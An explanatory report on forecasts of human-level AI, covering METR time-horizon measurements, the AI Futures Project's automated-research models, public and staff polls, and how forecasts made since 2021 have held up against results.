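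Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes the method. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to the Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the question was about feasibility, not adoption.

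The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed over how fast it would improve. More than half of the Anthropic staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of their current work, while 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. The staff have used AI more intensively. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of them said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work.

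Factors other than experience may also explain the answers. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in the company's success. The poll can't show how much each factor matters. Anthropic stresses that its employees' answers are not a company forecast.

The public's 39% excludes adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of respondents depending on the question. Counting them would lower the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

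Morning Consult repeated the poll with 7,613 adults from September 17 to 24, and the share rose to 44%. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof on September 8, but the poll doesn't show whether that caused the increase.

Both percentages are shares of respondents who expect the discovery, not probabilities that it will happen. If every employee considered such a discovery 60% likely by 2030, all of them could say they expected it, and the poll would show 100%. The milestone is also much narrower than human-level AI, because a system that made one great discovery in chemistry might still be unable to run a chemistry department. The polls are better evidence of how much the two groups disagree than of when human-level AI will arrive.

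### Incentives when the answer is decades away

Scoring encourages people to forecast carefully only if they expect to see their scores. Metaculus will close its general AI question on December 24, 2199, or earlier if someone builds a qualifying system. A user who correctly predicts general AI in 2090 will probably not live to see that forecast scored.

The delay could also push forecasts earlier. Suppose a user gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 and cares only about points awarded by then. The question can be settled by 2036 only if general AI has arrived, so the user would score best by putting all the probability before 2036, even while thinking a later date more than twice as likely. Many people on Metaculus probably forecast out of interest or for their reputation, and nobody knows how large this effect is.

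Kurzweil and Kapor's bet avoids the problem because it has a deadline, so the skeptic can also win. Questions such as "Will this happen by 2030?" have the same advantage, but they give no information about later years.

Real money doesn't solve the problem either. Consider a contract that pays $1 in 2050 if human-level AI exists by then. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 24 years is worth about 39 cents today, so even a trader who was certain of winning would have no reason to pay more. Reading that price as a 39% probability would greatly underestimate the trader's confidence.

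Asking the expert panel to forecast its own votes works for a vote in 2030, if the institute still polls the panelists then, but is of little use for a vote in 2050, when many of them will have retired and the panel may no longer exist. In practice, the institute can reward accuracy only on questions that resolve soon, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026.

A good record on those questions is some reason to trust a forecaster's longer-range forecasts, but skill may not carry over to other subjects. Superforecasters earned their title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, and Todd found that they underestimated the AI progress of the previous 18 months by more than AI experts did.

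## Forecasts from task length and automated AI research

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and some forecasters extend that trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They have to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a human engineer, and whether the trend will last until then, but they don't need to estimate the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind. It moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

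### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks that range from one second to 16 hours. METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length.
2. An AI model with access to software tools attempts each task several times.
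3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years of experience, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements. They know as little about the project as a new employee would, so someone familiar with the work would probably finish faster.

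The curve has this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>s</sup>)*

In the 2025 measurements, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes *s* about 0.86. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, would therefore succeed at 80% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If the same curve held at very high success rates, its 99% horizon would be about 15 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

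The time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than a person at the tasks they can complete. Among tasks at a system's 50% horizon, the chance of success can vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

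### The growth of the time horizon

METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In January, METR (2026) revised its measurements with more long tasks and new testing software. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, puts growth at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

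METR updated the measure again on November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on public models. The new set includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

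| Measurement published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 48-fold in 20 months. That is 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. This matches the reported trend only approximately because METR changed its tasks during the period.

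The post about the January revision predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for correct results. AI companies could increase their spending on this training quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it was a large part. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

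### From three hours to a work-year

Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Suppose that an AI could replace a software engineer once it could complete projects that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, with the same reliability. The number of doublings still needed is:

*log<sub>2</sub>(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3*

At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months and ends around mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, it takes 65 months and ends in late 2031.

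| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | early 2029 | mid-2029 |
| 4 months | mid-2029 | around the end of 2029 |
| 7 months | late 2031 | autumn 2032 |

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the target. Tripling the target adds less than a year in every row, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds more than two years.

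Starting from the November measurement gives a similar date. If Astra's horizon of one work week is for 50% success, and its horizon for 80% success is a fifth as long, it can complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. That leaves eight doublings, which would take until spring 2029 at 3.6 months each.

The work-year target is a guess. METR says that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate jobs with 8-hour days, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that any particular length marks the point at which AI can replace programmers.

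### Objections to the time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend may not apply to other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) used other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, some of them with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. A type of task with a horizon a thousand times shorter would be about ten doublings behind, or more than three years even at four months per doubling.

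The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. The type of task matters even within software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on a random selection of an AI company's internal tasks.

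With a four-month doubling time, using internal tasks would delay the date by only four to six months, while using easily checked tasks would bring it forward by almost a year and a half. Both figures hold only if the gaps stay the same size. Redwood Research had expected easily checked tasks to have an advantage of only about fourfold, but the current gap is about five times that.

Long tasks are scarce because paying people to do them is expensive. In the January revision, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for comparing the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning projects, which AI companies train their models to do. A company could noticeably lengthen its model's horizon by getting it to solve one or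 two more of them.

The shortage of long tasks became acute in 2026. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a very wide margin of error. The November update added longer tasks to address this.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that these uncertainties affect the horizon much more than its growth rate. METR treats each human completion time as exact, even if it is based on a few attempts or a guess. The reanalysis allowed for errors in those times and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failures made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

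An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon matters little for a long extrapolation, because it moves the date by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would affect the growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional.

Another statistical problem is that multiplying a task's length by ten does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could make progress look too fast while models' horizons were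 rising through the easier range. It doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

### "AI 2027" and its first model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence by the end of the year. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wrote it because people often mentioned possible disasters without working through how events would unfold.

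The scenario in *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then about 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. In the comment thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the authors explained that the scenario was close to the single years most of them thought likeliest, around 2027 or 2028.

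Another commenter pointed out that a scenario built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next event will usually be too fast. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each will most likely take one month but takes two on average because of occasional long delays. A scenario in which every step takes its most likely time ends after ten months, but the project would take 20 on average.

The group also published a mathematical model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon and assigned a substantial probability to each doubling taking less time than the one before. The blogger titotal criticized this assumption in June 2025.

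Such a curve is problematic because it reaches an infinite time horizon by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. AI's present ability then has little effect on the forecast. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, AI reaches 2,000 hours after about 34 months. Starting from one second, it takes about 41 months. A 900-fold difference in the starting horizon therefore changes the date by only seven months, compared with 44 months if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months.

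Titotal argued that the authors had given too little evidence for this curve, and found places where their code did not match their written description. Lifland accepted several errors and corrected the model, but defended accelerating growth. A person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. Steady doubling would also never produce an AI that could complete tasks of any length, because such an AI would have an infinite time horizon.

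Lifland's argument shows that the growth could accelerate, but not when or by how much. METR found that steady exponential growth fit the measurements up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about this acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from the time horizon, because it can lead to vastly different dates. Lifland was also glad he had not relied fully on the first model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. In August he still thought his own median of 2030 looked closer to the truth.

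### From automated coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project replaced its first model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model connects coding with research in five steps:

1. It estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to become an Automated Coder. In the original version, the authors chose the time horizon that such an AI would need and extended the trend until it reached that length.
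2. It forecasts how fast effective compute will grow as companies add chips and researchers and improve their methods.
3. As AI does more of the coding, researchers can test more ideas. They find better methods sooner, and effective compute grows faster.
4. AI also acquires research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. When its taste and its coding are together good enough, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher.
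5. The automated researchers keep improving AI until it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

A company could automate all its programming and still need people with good research taste to decide which programs to write. Lifland's median assumption is that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. An AI that codes perfectly but has poor taste could therefore waste much of its advantage, especially if each experiment uses a lot of computing time.

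The table shows how the main authors' forecasts have moved.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 2028, for AGI | 2030, for the superhuman coder | First forecast |
| December 2025 | late 2029, for the Automated Coder | 2032, for the Automated Coder | Less help expected from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | mid-2028, for the Automated Coder | mid-2030, for the Automated Coder | Faster growth in the time horizon |
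| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New evidence from coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, for the Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

In 2025, the forecasts moved to later dates mainly because of a revised estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The first model assumed large gains from partial automation, but the December model assumed smaller ones, so projected progress toward the Automated Coder took longer.

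The authors reversed most of that move within four months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's January revision and results from new models. Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

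By plain extrapolation, task length would take about 60 months to grow from 3.1 hours to three work-years if it doubled every 5.5 months. With Kokotajlo's changes, a target of one work-year and a doubling time of 4 months, it would take about 37 months. The faster doubling time accounts for about 16 of the 23 months saved, and the lower target for the rest.

The update also mentions that researchers at AI companies still predicted automated research sooner than the authors did. The authors gave this little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

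### Forecasting from coding speed

In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues now preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

*months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))*

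Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives 1 and 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 5 × log<sub>2</sub>(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028.

This method has a clearer target than the time-horizon method does, but its starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 in August gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

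Employees may also exaggerate the benefit of a product their company sells. A constant exaggeration would affect the growth rate of the reported uplift less than its level. The reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 had doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of its usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

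The group also made a forecast from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of ability, and the group guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

Kokotajlo's inputs gave nearly the same date with all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The authors acknowledge that they might have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

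They also adjusted the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. From August onward, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

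### The November 2026 forecast

The largest change came less than three months later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR had spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's researchers examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

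Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7. This is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing time, which more productive employees don't create. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November.

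The authors tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher from the new evidence:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
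| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model of the research feedback loop by Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

For the last method, the authors ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that showed the observed acceleration in November 2026. Requiring the runs to also match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gave later dates, because it ruled out some of the fastest growth. Since the original model gave the November figure such a low probability, the remaining runs are at the edge of what the authors thought possible. The authors are still looking for the reason the model was wrong.

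All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on the same uncertain evidence from one company. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on which benchmarks METR uses and how it analyzes them, and falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes models from other companies. If 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration were due to AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.3.

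Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other forecasters also took the findings seriously. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met if AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if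 the acceleration kept compounding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered the findings strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of the pace refutes the view that computing time already prevents extra labor from speeding up research. However, computing time could still become a bottleneck once AI supplies far more labor.

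METR's November update, published ten days after the AI Futures Project's forecast, included a more direct test of research taste. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, in earlier preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

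The two results are compatible if AI has learned to choose well when it can practice on problems with known answers, but still chooses badly when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea is good. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need to choose well in both cases. If the straight-line forecast of research taste is based only on choices that can be checked quickly, it predicts too early a date, even if AI automates coding on schedule.

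## How forecasts made since 2021 have turned out

It is too early to check a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also predicted what AI would do within a few years, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Most groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability, especially in mathematics. Several well-known predictions of sudden change outside the laboratory were wrong because change came more slowly than predicted.

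### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on four benchmarks over the next four years. The best known was MATH, a set of competition problems released by his research group. At the time, AI could solve 6.9% of them. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind, competing for $5,000 in prizes on each question, expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*), close to what they had expected for 2025.

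The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. Had it come out a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Even so, the forecasts should have allowed for a jump of that size. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, but that explains only part of the problem. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit, yet its forecast for 2026 gave AI only about a 25% chance of scoring above 50.3%.

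AI also beat the forecast on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, scoring about 68% against a predicted 57%. It fell somewhat short of the forecast on the one benchmark that measured robustness, which uses images altered to fool the system.

A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, judged that Metaculus users had done about as well as he had, with both results well inside their ranges. The Hypermind forecasters had again been far too low on MMLU. He had expected AI researchers to do worse than professional forecasters, because the researchers he talked to casually had underestimated progress. Researchers did better when they entered formal forecasts, perhaps because they were more careful or because only the well-informed ones took part.

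Those formal forecasts came from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to AI achievements that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
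|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes badly surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, since one improvement in language models can raise every score. But the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'.

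Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, their median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Forecasters who expect little change do better on slow-moving technologies than on fast-moving ones. The typical forecaster in either group was less accurate than an extrapolation of the current trend.

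### The AI Digest survey of 2025

One group predicted AI developments in 2025 fairly well. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
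|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
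| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because two errors happened to cancel. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so their forecast was too low before 2025 had begun. Those who answered afterward forecast slightly too high.

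Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that figure, at the top of the growth rates most respondents mentioned, gives only $19.2 billion.

Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they judged their own uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain it. The ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the benchmarks, which is good, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

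These respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) unusually soon. Half expected it by 2030, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at 2047. People who expect fast progress will look skillful in any year when progress is fast, so one year of accurate forecasts is limited evidence of skill.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast some of the same things less accurately. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panelists made. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. So the typical panelist's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents' correct forecast for the end of 2025, even though the panelists had about seven more months of evidence. The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro,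 a programming benchmark. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average, and AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while panelists were still answering, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

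The panel's median dates for AI completing an eight-hour task at the same success rate were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The ratio in METR's older measurements suggests that GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of a work week, or eight hours. If so, AI reached that length in November 2026.

Todd compared many such forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts came closer but were still too low. On the panel's time-horizon questions, however, the superforecasters were slightly more accurate than the experts.

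He gives two reasons for his own misses, which probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that steady exponential growth looks slow at the bottom of a scale. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in six months hardly seems to have moved. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64% after another two years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months will forecast 12%.

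### Mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. A panel of experts surveyed in 2025 seems to have done much better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the most optimistic quarter gave at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% or less.

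The two forecasts are closer than they appear. Suppose that the chance of a solution is the same every year. If someone gives a probability *P* that it will happen within *T* years, the chance that it happens within the first *t* years is:

*1 − (1 − P)<sup>t/T</sup>*

For the surveyed researchers, *P* is 50% and *T* is about 29 years, which gives a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. For the panel, *P* is 60% and *T* is about 15 years, which gives a chance of about 6% for the single year up to September 2026. The panel's question was also easier, since substantial help would have counted. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. All of them considered what happened very unlikely, and the 28-year gap exaggerates how much worse the researchers' judgment was.

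A few people did expect it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose July 2025 prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Forecasts made as late as January 2026 were still too cautious about mathematics. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made for the year. In each of five areas, she had given AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by December and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Her easier mathematics task was to solve the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and by August AI had solved every problem.

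The harder task was to write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. By then AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though some readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write such a paper alone. Cotra considers that AI has exceeded the prediction in spirit.

AI progressed more slowly at planning events. She found no convincing case of an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Across all five areas, she estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

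### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave numbers and dates for its scenario, so it too can be scored. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule. The overall figure was about 0.65 in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised it to about 0.75 in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it between 0.7 and 0.9.

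In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 0.9 times the pace, they would fall between spring 2027 and spring 2028. These dates assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so their own calculation gave later dates, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

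Progress on individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

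The forecasters also graded their own predictions and had to choose how to combine the grades. Averaging by category gave the figure of about 0.65, while averaging over individual predictions gave 0.75. They published every grade in a spreadsheet, so readers can combine them differently.

In February, AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario had predicted, but by November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of schedule. Their calculation depends on METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. If the estimate is roughly right, the scenario predicted this speed-up, which drives its ending, too late, although it predicted most other developments too early.

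### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest claims with near deadlines, and several have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as missed. Company leaders made three of the four, all due by the end of 2025:

- Elon Musk of xAI: "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025".
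- Dario Amodei of Anthropic: "AI writes 90% of code".
- Sam Altman of OpenAI: "AI agents join the workforce in 2025".

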